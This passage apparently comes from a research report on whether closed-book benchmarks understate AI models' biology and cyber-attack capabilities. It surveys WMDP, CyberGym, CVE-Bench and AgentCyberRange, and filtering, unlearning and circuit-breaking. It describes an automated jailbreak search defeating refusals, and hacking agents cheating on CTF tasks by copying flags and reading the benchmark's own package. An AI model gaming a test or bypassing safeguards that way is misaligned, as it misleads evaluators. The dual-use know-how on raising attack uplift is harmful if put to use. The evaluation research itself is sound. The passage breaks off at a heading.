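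But the lower bound applies to the task in the test. A pass shows that a model can do the threat task only if the proxy is at least as hard as that task, which is the reverse of the requirement for a failure. A proxy that met both requirements would have to be exactly as hard as the threat task. So if a model fails an easy virology quiz with the textbook open, that can be evidence of inability, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger.

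A model can also pass for the wrong reason. The question and its answer may have been in its training data. Messick calls this "construct-irrelevant easiness", and gives the example of a reading test whose passage some readers already know well. The format may also reveal the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology relevant to weapons, where random guessing would score 25%. Clymer and colleagues propose an illustrative danger threshold of 50% for a set of bioweapons questions, so a model could almost reach it on a similarly flawed set without knowing any biology.

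*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that high accuracy does not establish competence unless researchers have ruled out shortcuts. To reduce shortcuts in their tests, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions.

Better questions would remove the shortcuts, but even a genuine pass does not measure uplift. A developer who trusts a spurious failure may release a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas trusting a spurious pass may lead to safeguards that the model did not need.

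## Biology and chemistry questions with and without reference material

Researchers studying dangerous biology and chemistry repeatedly use a few written tests, including WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, and mostly give them to models closed-book. How much a search engine would raise a low score depends on the questions, which differ considerably across the three tests.

### What the three tests ask

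*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Questions about real weapons would help attackers, so the benchmark covers knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, lies close to it or forms part of it. In the standard procedure, software shows the model a question with four options and records which of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. This is about as closed-book as a test can be, because the model cannot look anything up or write out any reasoning before it answers.

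LAB-Bench covers practical research skills in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) lists its question types, which include recalling findings from the literature, reading figures and tables, navigating databases, troubleshooting protocols and manipulating DNA sequences. A biologist can look up a database entry, but a model tested closed-book must have memorised it, so failing the database questions is poor evidence of how the model would do with access to the database. Questions that supply the table to be read depend much less on outside references.

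Models have improved enough on LAB-Bench that researchers have built a harder successor, *LABBench2* (2026). Current models' accuracy is 26% to 46% lower on the new benchmark, depending on the model and the subtask. Harder questions help track progress in research, but they are less suited to an inability argument, which needs a test no harder than the attack.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

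### Experts with the internet, models without it

Researchers gave the virology test's questions to experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The experts scored about 22%. Models answered in a single attempt through a standard multiple-choice template, without search.

These conditions favour the experts, which makes a model's win more convincing. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the leading model of the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. They found similar gaps on two related tests. Models averaged 41% and experts 31% on questions about human pathogens, and 49% and 33% on molecular biology. Better references cannot explain the models' higher scores. But the experts had limited time and no colleagues to ask, so the results do not show that models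 outperform a working laboratory.

A model that scores below the experts is much harder to interpret. It may know less virology than they do, or it may know as much and have missed a detail that they looked up. The format adds to the difficulty because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has six statements and a model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. It would get about 18% of questions right (0.75⁶), which is below the experts' score. If references raised its accuracy on each statement to 90%, it would get 53% right. A developer who had only the first figure might conclude that the model knew less than a virologist.

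Reporting how close wrong answers were to the correct ones would partly fix this. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements each person in their study would have had to add or remove to reach the correct answer. The same count would distinguish models that are usually off by one statement from models that are guessing.

Evaluators sometimes also compare scores from different sets of questions. In the full virology test, 172 of the 279 questions need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the other 107 and warns against reading the result as a score on the whole test. It also says that the expert score on the human pathogen test comes from subsets of questions given to particular experts. If a text-only model scores a few points below the experts, the cause could be access to references, the choice of questions or the model.

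The obvious fix is to let the model use the same resources the experts used. This should be easier for the virology test than for LAB-Bench, because the virology test's answers are not public and a model with a browser is less likely to find them. LAB-Bench is public, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study came across its questions in full while searching the web.

### What a low WMDP score shows

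Li and colleagues write that because WMDP measures knowledge of hazardous topics, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. This looks a lot like an inability argument. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

This has decent support as a claim about what a model has stored. While building the test, the team removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and later used them as a hidden test. Two models scored about as well on the hidden questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team applied unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. A low public score therefore seems to indicate that a model lacks more dangerous knowledge too, at least for these two models and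 this method of unlearning.

The team also checked whether the knowledge was gone. Unlearning reduced the larger model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) got past the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it got only gibberish from the unlearned one. In all these checks, the team looked for knowledge inside the model and never put a relevant paper in the prompt.

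A model that fails a closed-book test may still help an attacker, because the attacker can supply what the model does not know. This problem especially affects WMDP's biology questions, many of which Li and colleagues took from open-access papers. They also say that two of the areas covered consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. If a model fails those questions, its user could probably paste in the missing information. The failure therefore does not show that a model with search would be unable to help, unless somebody shows that the model cannot use what it finds.

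Low scores may be more informative on the cybersecurity questions. Nearly half of them, 1,090 of 2,225, belong to categories in which the model reviews assembly code, a function or a network packet. If the question includes the code, the model already has most of what it needs, so a failure is more likely to reflect weak reasoning. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the test came out, scored 82% on the biology questions but only 52% on the cybersecurity ones. This is consistent with the cybersecurity questions requiring more than recall, although the two sets differ in other ways.

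Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass by having memorised facts it does not understand. They suggest writing future questions from papers published after a model's training ended. This would make a pass more trustworthy, but a closed-book failure would be almost no evidence of inability, because the model could not have memorised those papers. Supplying the papers with the questions would make a much better test of inability.

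### Models trained without the hazardous text

The most direct evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered training data to keep language models from learning about biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To build the filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strict version of the filter removed any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those classified as harmless. The researchers also trained an unfiltered model of the same design for comparison.

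The filter worked well on closed-book tests. When the researchers scored each WMDP answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology. They also largely withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. A developer with only these results would seem to have an excellent inability argument.

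The researchers then built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions to see how models performed when given the missing text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and a non-expert had to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The abstracts came from the same collection that had supplied the filter's key terms, so the questions covered the kind of material the filter had removed. Models took the test either closed-book, with only the question, or open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

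When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it. A model that fails from memory can therefore still succeed with references, even when heavy retraining has not restored the missing knowledge.

Giving a model a document is also much cheaper than retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good data may deter attackers from retraining filtered models, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who uses the model open-book needs only the papers relevant to their question.

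Circuit-breaking, a different safeguard, trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Filtered models with this extra training did resist answering correctly, even when the answer was in the prompt. The protection failed when the researchers retrained the models on biothreat text and then supplied the abstract as well.

| Model | Knowledge of the topic from memory | With the abstract | With retraining and the abstract |
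|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Moderate | Answers well | Answers well |
| Filtered | Little | Answers well | Answers well |
| Filtered, with circuit-breaking | Little | Resists answering | No longer resists |

The second and third models would score about the same on a closed-book test, but only the third is any safer when a user can give it relevant papers. Its failure on an open-book test is real evidence of inability if outsiders cannot retrain it, but much weaker evidence once its weights are public.

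Li and colleagues' unlearned models may resemble the third row more than the second. Their method also interferes with the model's internal processing, and the gibberish suggests that a hazardous topic disrupts the model's output altogether. Such a model might fail even with reference material, but confirming this would require an open-book test.

### What the abstracts leave out

O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test is close to a reading comprehension exercise. The passage contained the answer, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the passage. An attacker who already had the right abstract would hardly need a model to read it. The experiment shows that filtered models can use hazardous text, but it doesn't show that they could help someone make a weapon.

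The models did not have to find the abstract among thousands of others, notice that two papers disagreed, or combine a method from one with a measurement from another. A small model could fail at any of these steps. It is also unclear how much background a model needs to follow a full methods section rather than a short abstract. Ten papers in the prompt may be plenty for a filtered model that has picked up the basics of virology from ordinary biology texts, but may not be enough for one that never learned them. A test with whole papers, and questions that need more than one of them, would help to settle this.

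O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak by current standards. They were small, worked only with text and had not been trained to follow instructions. A larger model trained on filtered data would probably make better use of the same papers, so the study's open-book results are more likely to understate the problem than overstate it.

Some evidence about the search step comes from unfiltered models. Zhang and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 a long virology design task based on a published paper. The models did not receive the paper but had access to the web and other tools. They consistently found and cited the appropriate literature, although two of the four refused most or all of the prompts. Their knowledge of virology presumably guided their searches, an advantage a filtered model might lack.

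O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers could use the gap between the two conditions. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could train it on filtered data, then connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. The model's closed-book score would then apply only to users without access to the library, and only if they couldn't obtain the papers themselves.

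### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters, the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot wanted to weaken the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities without harming its general programming. On the company's internal test, the filtered model scored 81% and an unfiltered version scored 90.5%.

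The filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded 81% of the time. InternetUA adds that, according to Moonshot, the filtered model still outperforms its predecessor, so at least part of the improvement must have come from something other than the removed data.

This effect is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues saw in biology. They suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of training documents. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read unfamiliar code and test its ideas can probably rediscover much of what the filter removed.

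InternetUA describes the test as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, but does not specify whether the model could consult documentation, descriptions of known flaws or the web. This affects how to interpret the 9.5-point drop. If the model had no references, an attacker might recover some of the lost performance by supplying them, for instance with the collection of 85,000 vulnerabilities that Google saw attackers experimenting with. If the model had good references and still scored lower, the filter removed a capability that looking things up does not easily replace.

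Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that outsiders could not check its figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. With the weights, researchers can test the filtered model on similar tasks with and without references. They would also need the unfiltered version to find out how much of the gap between the two versions the references close.

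### The same model with and without tools

Giving a model tools does not always make it more accurate. ChemCrow and Coscientist, two chemistry agents from 2023, connected language models to outside tools. In 2024 another team built ChemToolAgent, an enhanced version of ChemCrow, and found that it did not consistently outperform the same models working alone. The team concluded that specialised tasks such as predicting a chemical synthesis call for specialised tools, while exam-style questions depend more on sound reasoning. This is a problem for inability arguments based on exam-style questions, because making a chemical weapon is more like a synthesis problem than an exam.

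In a more recent comparison, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Science Edge Evaluation*) wrote 1,116 questions on biology, chemistry and materials science, based on published papers and laboratory data. Most came with material such as spectra, microscope images or photographs of gels, and the team removed or rewrote questions that a model could answer from the text alone. The questions are about ordinary research, not weapons. Of the 28 models tested without tools, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 54.9%.

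The team then let eleven of the models search the web. All but Gemini could also run code, for example to measure something in an image. Using these tools was optional. Accuracy rose for all eleven models, but Gemini's rose only to 56.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash improved most, from 36.6% to 45.5%. The runs with and without tools did not always use the same software interface, which may explain some of the differences.

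The score without tools was a good guide to the score with tools for Gemini but not for Qwen. If the danger threshold had been 40%, a developer would have declared Qwen safe based on its score without tools, but not based on its score with them.

Han and colleagues also traced individual answers. They attributed 708 corrections to the tools, along with 250 new errors on questions that models had answered correctly without them, or roughly one new error for every three corrections. The eleven models attempted about 12,300 questions in total, so the tools changed fewer than one answer in twelve.

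| How tools corrected an answer | Share | How tools spoiled an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a fact | 48.2% | Combining evidence badly | 47.8% |
| Analysing an image with code | 37.3% | Choosing the wrong action | 25.1% |
| Cross-checking information | 10.5% | Misreading what a tool returned | 16.6% |
| Calculating with code | 4.1% | Overthinking without stopping | 10.5% |

Retrieved facts account for around 340 of the corrections, or less than 3% of all attempts. The figure is so low partly because the models' most common problem was reading images imprecisely, and the next was falling back on familiar patterns when the image showed something else. A search engine does little to fix either. These models look more like the weak reasoner in the earlier invented example, whose score stays low even with references, than like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which needed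 only the missing text.

Giving the models relevant images helped more than letting them search for information. When Han and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points across the 28 models, while no model gained more than nine points from tools. An attacker who can upload a photograph of his failed experiment may get more help from a model than one who only lets it browse. Evaluators who run only the text-only part of the virology test can't measure how much images help.

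The results from models that went wrong with tools partly support closed-book testing. A weak model may retrieve a true but irrelevant fact and abandon a correct answer, so an evaluator cannot assume that every source an attacker adds will help. But an attacker who can check which answer is right can run the model with and without sources and compare the results. An evaluator could allow for this by counting a question as solved if the model gets it right in either condition. That would be a generous estimate of the attacker's success, particularly for laboratory work, where checking an answer may take weeks.

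The Science Edge Evaluation gave the models general web search, but no curated collection of papers, scientific database or specialist chemistry tool. The hackers who build libraries for their models give them more than that. So the small gains are good evidence of how much casual browsing helps with this kind of question, but weaker evidence of how much a well-prepared attacker could improve the models' answers.

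Refusals distort some of the scores too. Anthropic's Claude models declined some questions about viruses and how they interact with their hosts, and Han and colleagues marked those answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues also scored refusals as zero on their virology design task. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable when measuring how useful a model is to scientists. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so an evaluator needs a version of the model that will answer in both conditions. Otherwise the closed-book and open-book scores may agree only because the model refused both times.

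## Cyber tasks given with more or less information

Cyber tests allow the cleanest comparison between working with and without references, because evaluators can keep the target fixed and change only what they tell the agent. For the same vulnerable program, they can reveal nothing about the flaw, or supply the public advisory, the record of a crash, or the fix. Software then checks whether the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. The documents also reveal less of the task than in O'Brien and colleagues' biology test, where the passage contained the answer, because an agent that has read an advisory still has to produce a working attack.

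### What a public description adds

The best-known comparison is now mostly of historical interest. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, nearly all from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. An agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other models failed on all 15 even with the description.

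The description told the agent where to look and what kind of flaw to expect. Without it, the agent typically settled on one kind of attack and kept trying variations. It still identified the correct flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them, so the description probably also supplied details needed for the exploit. The agent had web search in both conditions, so the 7% is not a fully closed-book score. It suggests that web search is not much help to an agent that doesn't know what to search for.

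With only fifteen cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from about 62% to 96% with the description and from about 1% to 30% without it. The researchers also had to leave out closed-source software and any flaw they could not reproduce. The description clearly helped GPT-4, but the ratio of 87 to 7 is not a sound basis for correcting another model's score.

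Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, made the same comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Their agents, all running GPT-4o, exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and up to 25% in the one-day setting, where they received the description from a US government database. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result, so the 25% calls for some caution.)

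One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description. The researchers found from its logs that it had exploited easier flaws than the ones the descriptions covered. A payroll program, for example, had an easier flaw in its login form than on the page the public entry named. CVE-Bench accepts any of eight kinds of damage as a success, whichever flaw the agent uses. In the zero-day task, the agent can therefore look for any flaw that works, while the one-day description steers it towards a particular one.

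This reversal may rest on very few cases, since each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. But it shows that extra information can lead an agent to attack a harder target. A real attacker can ignore an advisory and try the login form, so here too a success in either condition should count. The reversal also means that a zero-day score on CVE-Bench does not measure how often agents rediscover the catalogued flaws.

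Much had changed by November 2026. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the same 40 tasks with three kinds of agent software.

| Agent software, all running GLM-5.2 | Without the description | With the description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| OpenCode, a general programming agent | 65% | 87.5% | 22.5 points |
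| DoGNAVY-Exploit, a team of agents built for this work | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 points |

The description mattered less when the software was better at searching for flaws. An evaluator who withheld the description and used the simplest software would have reported a score of 50% for a model that can solve every task. Missing references and poor elicitation can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate the same capability, and fixing either one corrects much of the error.

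The zero-day figures for recent models may also be less closed-book than they look. The CVE-Bench flaws became public in May and June 2024, so a model from 2026 was probably trained on some of their descriptions. For such a model, "zero-day" may only mean that the prompt left out the description. This was less of a problem for Fang and colleagues, because 11 of the 15 flaws they tested became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 still exploited nine of those 11 when given the descriptions.

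### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses finer steps and many more cases, drawn from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed version. According to earlier research it cites, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

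At Level 0, the agent gets only the source code of the vulnerable version. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a short description of the flaw (median 24 words). Level 2 adds a crash record that shows where in the code the program failed. Level 3 adds the fix and the source code of the fixed version. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at Level 0 and about 9.4% at Level 1. The crash record and the fix both raised its success rate well above its Level 1 rate.

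The Level 0 score greatly understates how useful the model would be for finding unknown flaws, because an agent gets no credit for finding a different flaw that remains in the fixed version. Wang, Shi and colleagues also let agents search the current versions of 431 projects for any flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, despite scoring only 3.5% at Level 0, and GPT-5 found 22. The agents searched a lot of software to find these, but an attacker could do the same.

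Memorisation does not seem to explain the scores. For four models, the researchers compared scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. But this comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones, of which there were only 142.

Two papers from November 2026 criticise the benchmark. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) call Level 1 the most realistic setting and write that Levels 2 and 3 "leak parts of the solution". They have in mind a developer who has just received a bug report and must work out how to trigger the bug when no fix exists yet.

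An attacker who targets unpatched systems usually starts later, after the vendor has published the fix. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that attackers routinely study fixes to find the flaw, so a test of this threat can fairly include the fix. Including the crash record is harder to justify. It comes from running a reference input that already triggers the flaw, and an attacker would have it only if somebody had published it. Each level includes everything from the levels below, so Level 3 contains the crash record as well as the fix. No level supplies just the description and the fix, which is what most attackers would have after disclosure. Evaluators could add such a level without collecting any new material.

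García-Carrasco and colleagues also tested twelve configurations of small open-weight models on ten CyberGym tasks at Level 1. Each configuration ran on a single graphics card and solved between 12 and 21 of its 30 runs. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. The failed runs went wrong at the next step, turning that explanation into a working input. More information about the location of the flaw would probably not have helped, so these failures are better evidence of a limit than GPT-4's failures without a description. But the test machine had no internet connection, compiler or Python interpreter, and anyone who runs these models at home can have all three.

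The other critique concerns the quality of the information. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked the materials for all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistencies in 338 (22.4%). In 110 tasks, the description and the fix both concern a different flaw from the one that caused the recorded crash. In another 205, the supposedly fixed version still contains a flaw that matches the description, so an agent that follows the description correctly may crash both versions and fail the task.

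Ding and Wu also ran GLM-5.3, a newer model in the same family as GLM-5.2, on the whole benchmark at Level 1. It passed 90.0% of the tasks in which they had found no inconsistency, 71.7% of those with an incompletely fixed version, and 63.6% of those with the wrong description and fix. The groups may also differ in difficulty, but errors in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures. An evaluator who supplies references therefore has to check that they are correct, or the open-book score will be too low.

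With web search switched off, GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of tasks overall, or 78.8% if only inputs that triggered the intended flaw count. The lower figure is a better measure of how well the model reproduces a given vulnerability, but the higher one is more relevant to an inability argument, because most of the difference comes from inputs that triggered some other real flaw, which an attacker might find just as useful.

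### Scores in the second half of 2026

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6% on CyberGym and at 93% on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks in the zero-day setting, which withholds the vulnerability description. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably do at least as well. Withholding the description from models this strong makes little difference on CVE-Bench, because they solve nearly everything without it. The information level matters much more for weaker models whose developers still make inability arguments.

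Agents still fail many tasks in harder tests. In ExploitGym, the agent receives a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and must build a full attack that takes control of the program or system. Wang, Guo and colleagues list public results on its 869 tasks, including 293 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol (34%) and 247 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (28%). The agents had a description of each vulnerability, so a missing description cannot explain the remaining failures, but limited time or weak agent software might. GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 tasks with a general programming agent, and 79 of a selected 225 with DoGNAVY-Exploit.

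### Whole applications and networks

In the benchmarks above, the agent usually attacks one program at a time. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test that is closer to a full intrusion. One part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, in which the agent starts from an entry point and tries to take over as much as it can.

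Both parts have three information levels. In the web part, Level 0 gives the agent only the application's address, Level 1 adds which pages are vulnerable, and Level 2 adds the type of each vulnerability. In the network part, Level 0 gives only the entry point and Level 1 adds a map of the network. Level 2 adds details of specific weaknesses, which can include the catalogue numbers of known flaws and the places where passwords have leaked.

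GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models tested, found and exploited an average of 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities at Level 0 and 33.0% at Level 2. On the network tasks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. On the web tasks, it helped most to learn which pages were vulnerable, which raised one agent's success rate by nearly 22 percentage points. Learning the type of flaw as well helped less, and did not help every model. The network map helped several models only a little, as they still had to work out how to get from one machine to the next.

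These results support Liu and colleagues' view that finding the vulnerable page is a major obstacle. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two steps from an application's front page but only 11% of those six steps away. Such failures reflect more than missing knowledge, because real attackers also have to explore an application. But an attacker who already knows the page from an advisory can skip that work, so a Level 0 score is a poor guide to how he would do.

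Repeated attempts helped almost as much as the hints. Over three attempts at Level 0, GPT-5.5 exploited 28.2% of the web vulnerabilities at least once, compared with an average of 33.0% per attempt at Level 2. In the network part, the figures were 43.9% and 46.3%. An evaluator who runs each task once without hints doesn't account for a real attacker's access to information or ability to keep trying.

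As with CyberGym, the web score leaves out some successes. The grader checks that the agent attacked one of the pages on the benchmark's list, but agents also found real flaws outside that list, including a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a popular tool for building image-generation workflows.

### Libraries of security knowledge

An attacker can also give an agent general reference material that does not mention the target, as the hackers with the collection of 85,000 old vulnerabilities did. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on 200 CTF tasks. Their agent could search 1,298 write-ups explaining how people solved other CTF tasks. The researchers left out every write-up from the competition that the test tasks came from, so the agent could not look up the solutions.

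The gains were small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19% of the tasks without the library, 21% with it, and 22% with a version that also stored links between related concepts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained one percentage point, while GPT-4.1 lost two and DeepSeek V3 lost one. On 200 tasks, a rise from 19% to 22% means six more tasks solved, which could easily be luck.

The choice of material mattered at least as much as having a library. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks with a collection of ordinary code and 16% with sample attack code. It solved 15.5% with all three collections together, less than with no library. Fewer than half of the documents the system retrieved passed its own relevance check.

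Wang, Guo and colleagues report a larger effect with a more recent model. Their system gives each agent expert notes that suit its role and the current stage of the attack. With GLM-5.3, the full system solved 30 of 40 selected ExploitGym tasks. Without the notes, it solved 24 and cost almost twice as much per task. The difference is still only six tasks. The larger gain could come from the stronger model, better-chosen notes or chance, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

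So far, general libraries have helped much less than a description of the exact flaw, at least when the agent software is simple. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who test models without a library, but it doesn't justify withholding the advisory for a flaw that is already public.

### What an attacker would have and what only the author knows

These benchmarks all describe their levels as a scale from less to more information. For a safety case, it matters more whether a real attacker could get the information. Advisories are public, and hackers such as APT45 already feed catalogue entries to models in bulk. But a real attacker couldn't get a list of the pages where the test's author planted flaws, because that list exists only as part of the test.

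The table sorts the levels on this basis, separating attacks on unpatched systems after a flaw becomes public from the search for unknown flaws.

| Test and level | Information the level adds | Who would have it | Threat it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, and CVE-Bench: no description | None about the flaw | Any attacker | Finding unknown flaws |
| Fang and colleagues, and CVE-Bench: description | Public description | Any attacker after disclosure | Unpatched systems |
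| CyberGym 0 | Source code | Any attacker, if the software is open-source | Finding unknown flaws |
| CyberGym 1 | Short description, rewritten from the developers' note on the fix | Any attacker after disclosure | Unpatched systems, but without the fix |
| CyberGym 2 | Crash record | The author, unless a public report includes it | Unpatched systems, if the record is public |
| CyberGym 3 | Fix and fixed source code | Any attacker once the fix is out | Unpatched systems, with the crash record as an extra |
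| AgentCyberRange web 0 | Address of the application | Any attacker | Finding unknown flaws |
| AgentCyberRange web 1 and 2 | Vulnerable pages, then types of flaw | Attackers for the 56 public flaws, only the author for the other 54 | A mixture of both |
| AgentCyberRange network 0 | Entry point | Any attacker | Intrusion by an outsider, using known or unknown flaws |
| AgentCyberRange network 1 | Map of the network | The author, or an insider | Intrusion with inside help |
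| AgentCyberRange network 2 | Specific weaknesses and places where passwords leaked | Catalogue entries are public, but only the author or an insider knows which machine has which weakness | Intrusion with a great deal of inside help |

The AgentCyberRange web levels are the hardest to classify. Of the 110 vulnerabilities, 56 were already public, 18 were real but undisclosed when the researchers collected them, and the researchers added the other 36. The same hint is therefore realistic for about half of the tasks and unrealistic for the rest. Separate scores for the public vulnerabilities and the others would make the results much more useful for a safety case.

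A developer who claims that a model cannot help attack unpatched systems has to test it with the description of the flaw and the fix. Failure without them is weak evidence, since GLM-5.2 rose from 50% to 85% on the simplest software when it was given more information. If the claim is that the model cannot find unknown flaws, the test is right to withhold the description, but the agent should still have manuals, records of older vulnerabilities, and any public source code. A safety case for a model that anyone can use needs both claims, because an attacker can choose the easier route, which for most targets is probably a published flaw.

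Giving a model information that only a task's author has is still useful when testing whether the model is unable to carry out an attack, because it makes the task easier than the real attack. GPT-5.5 missed about two-thirds of AgentCyberRange's web vulnerabilities per attempt even when it knew the page and the type of flaw, so not knowing where to look can't explain those misses.

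## Why evaluators restrict internet access

Evaluators who keep an agent offline usually know that real attackers have internet access, but they have two reasons for the restriction. First, the solutions to many public test tasks are on the web, and some agents with a connection have copied them instead of working them out. Second, some agents that could run commands over an open connection have interfered with computers and people that had nothing to do with the test.

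The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines solution contamination more exactly, as an agent solving a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and "what would be available in the realistic setting". So a lookup is contamination only if a real attacker could not have made it. An agent that downloads the walkthrough for a CTF task has cheated, because nobody publishes a walkthrough for breaking into a particular company. Reading a public advisory while attacking an unpatched system is not cheating, because a real attacker could read it too.

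### What web search added in *CTFusion*

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave web search to D-CIPHER, an existing hacking agent, and compared it with the original on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a public benchmark built from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The success rate was 12.59% without search and 24.07% with it. This seems to be a strong argument for open-book testing, since the agent appeared only about half as capable without search.

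The researchers then found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up it had found. In one run it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains the flags for every task, and read the answer there.

Lee and colleagues do not say how many of the extra solves came from copying, but their other figures allow a rough check. They ran three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 180 tasks, for 540 combinations of model and task, with up to three tries at each. Without search, the agent solved 68 of the 540, or 12.59%. With search, it solved 24.07%, which on the same basis is 130, so search added 62 solves. The agent copied flags 63 times, so copying could account for the whole gain.

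It could also account for much less. The 71 attempts come from all the logs, and the paper does not report how many led to an accepted flag. The agent may have copied the same flag on more than one try, or copied flags for tasks it could have solved by itself. For example, if 40 of the 63 copied flags gave it a solve it would otherwise have missed, the other 22 extra solves must have come from write-ups, legitimate references or luck.

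The set-up also encouraged lookups, since the sample plan in the agent's instructions began with a web search for "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this on the grounds that human players normally research a type of problem before they attempt it. They describe one task on which the agent did this properly, reading general guides to a class of attack and then working out the exploit from the program itself. But the agent without search solved the same task, so the example does not show that search helped.

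The researchers could have run a better experiment. They also entered agents in five live competitions, whose tasks were new and had no published write-ups, so a search agent could have improved its score only by using legitimate references. But they ran only agents without search there, and D-CIPHER solved 5.3% of the tasks. If search had doubled that figure too, it would have been good evidence that closed-book tests seriously underestimate hacking agents. If search had made no difference, copying would have been the likely explanation for the gain on the old tasks.

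### How often models look up the answers

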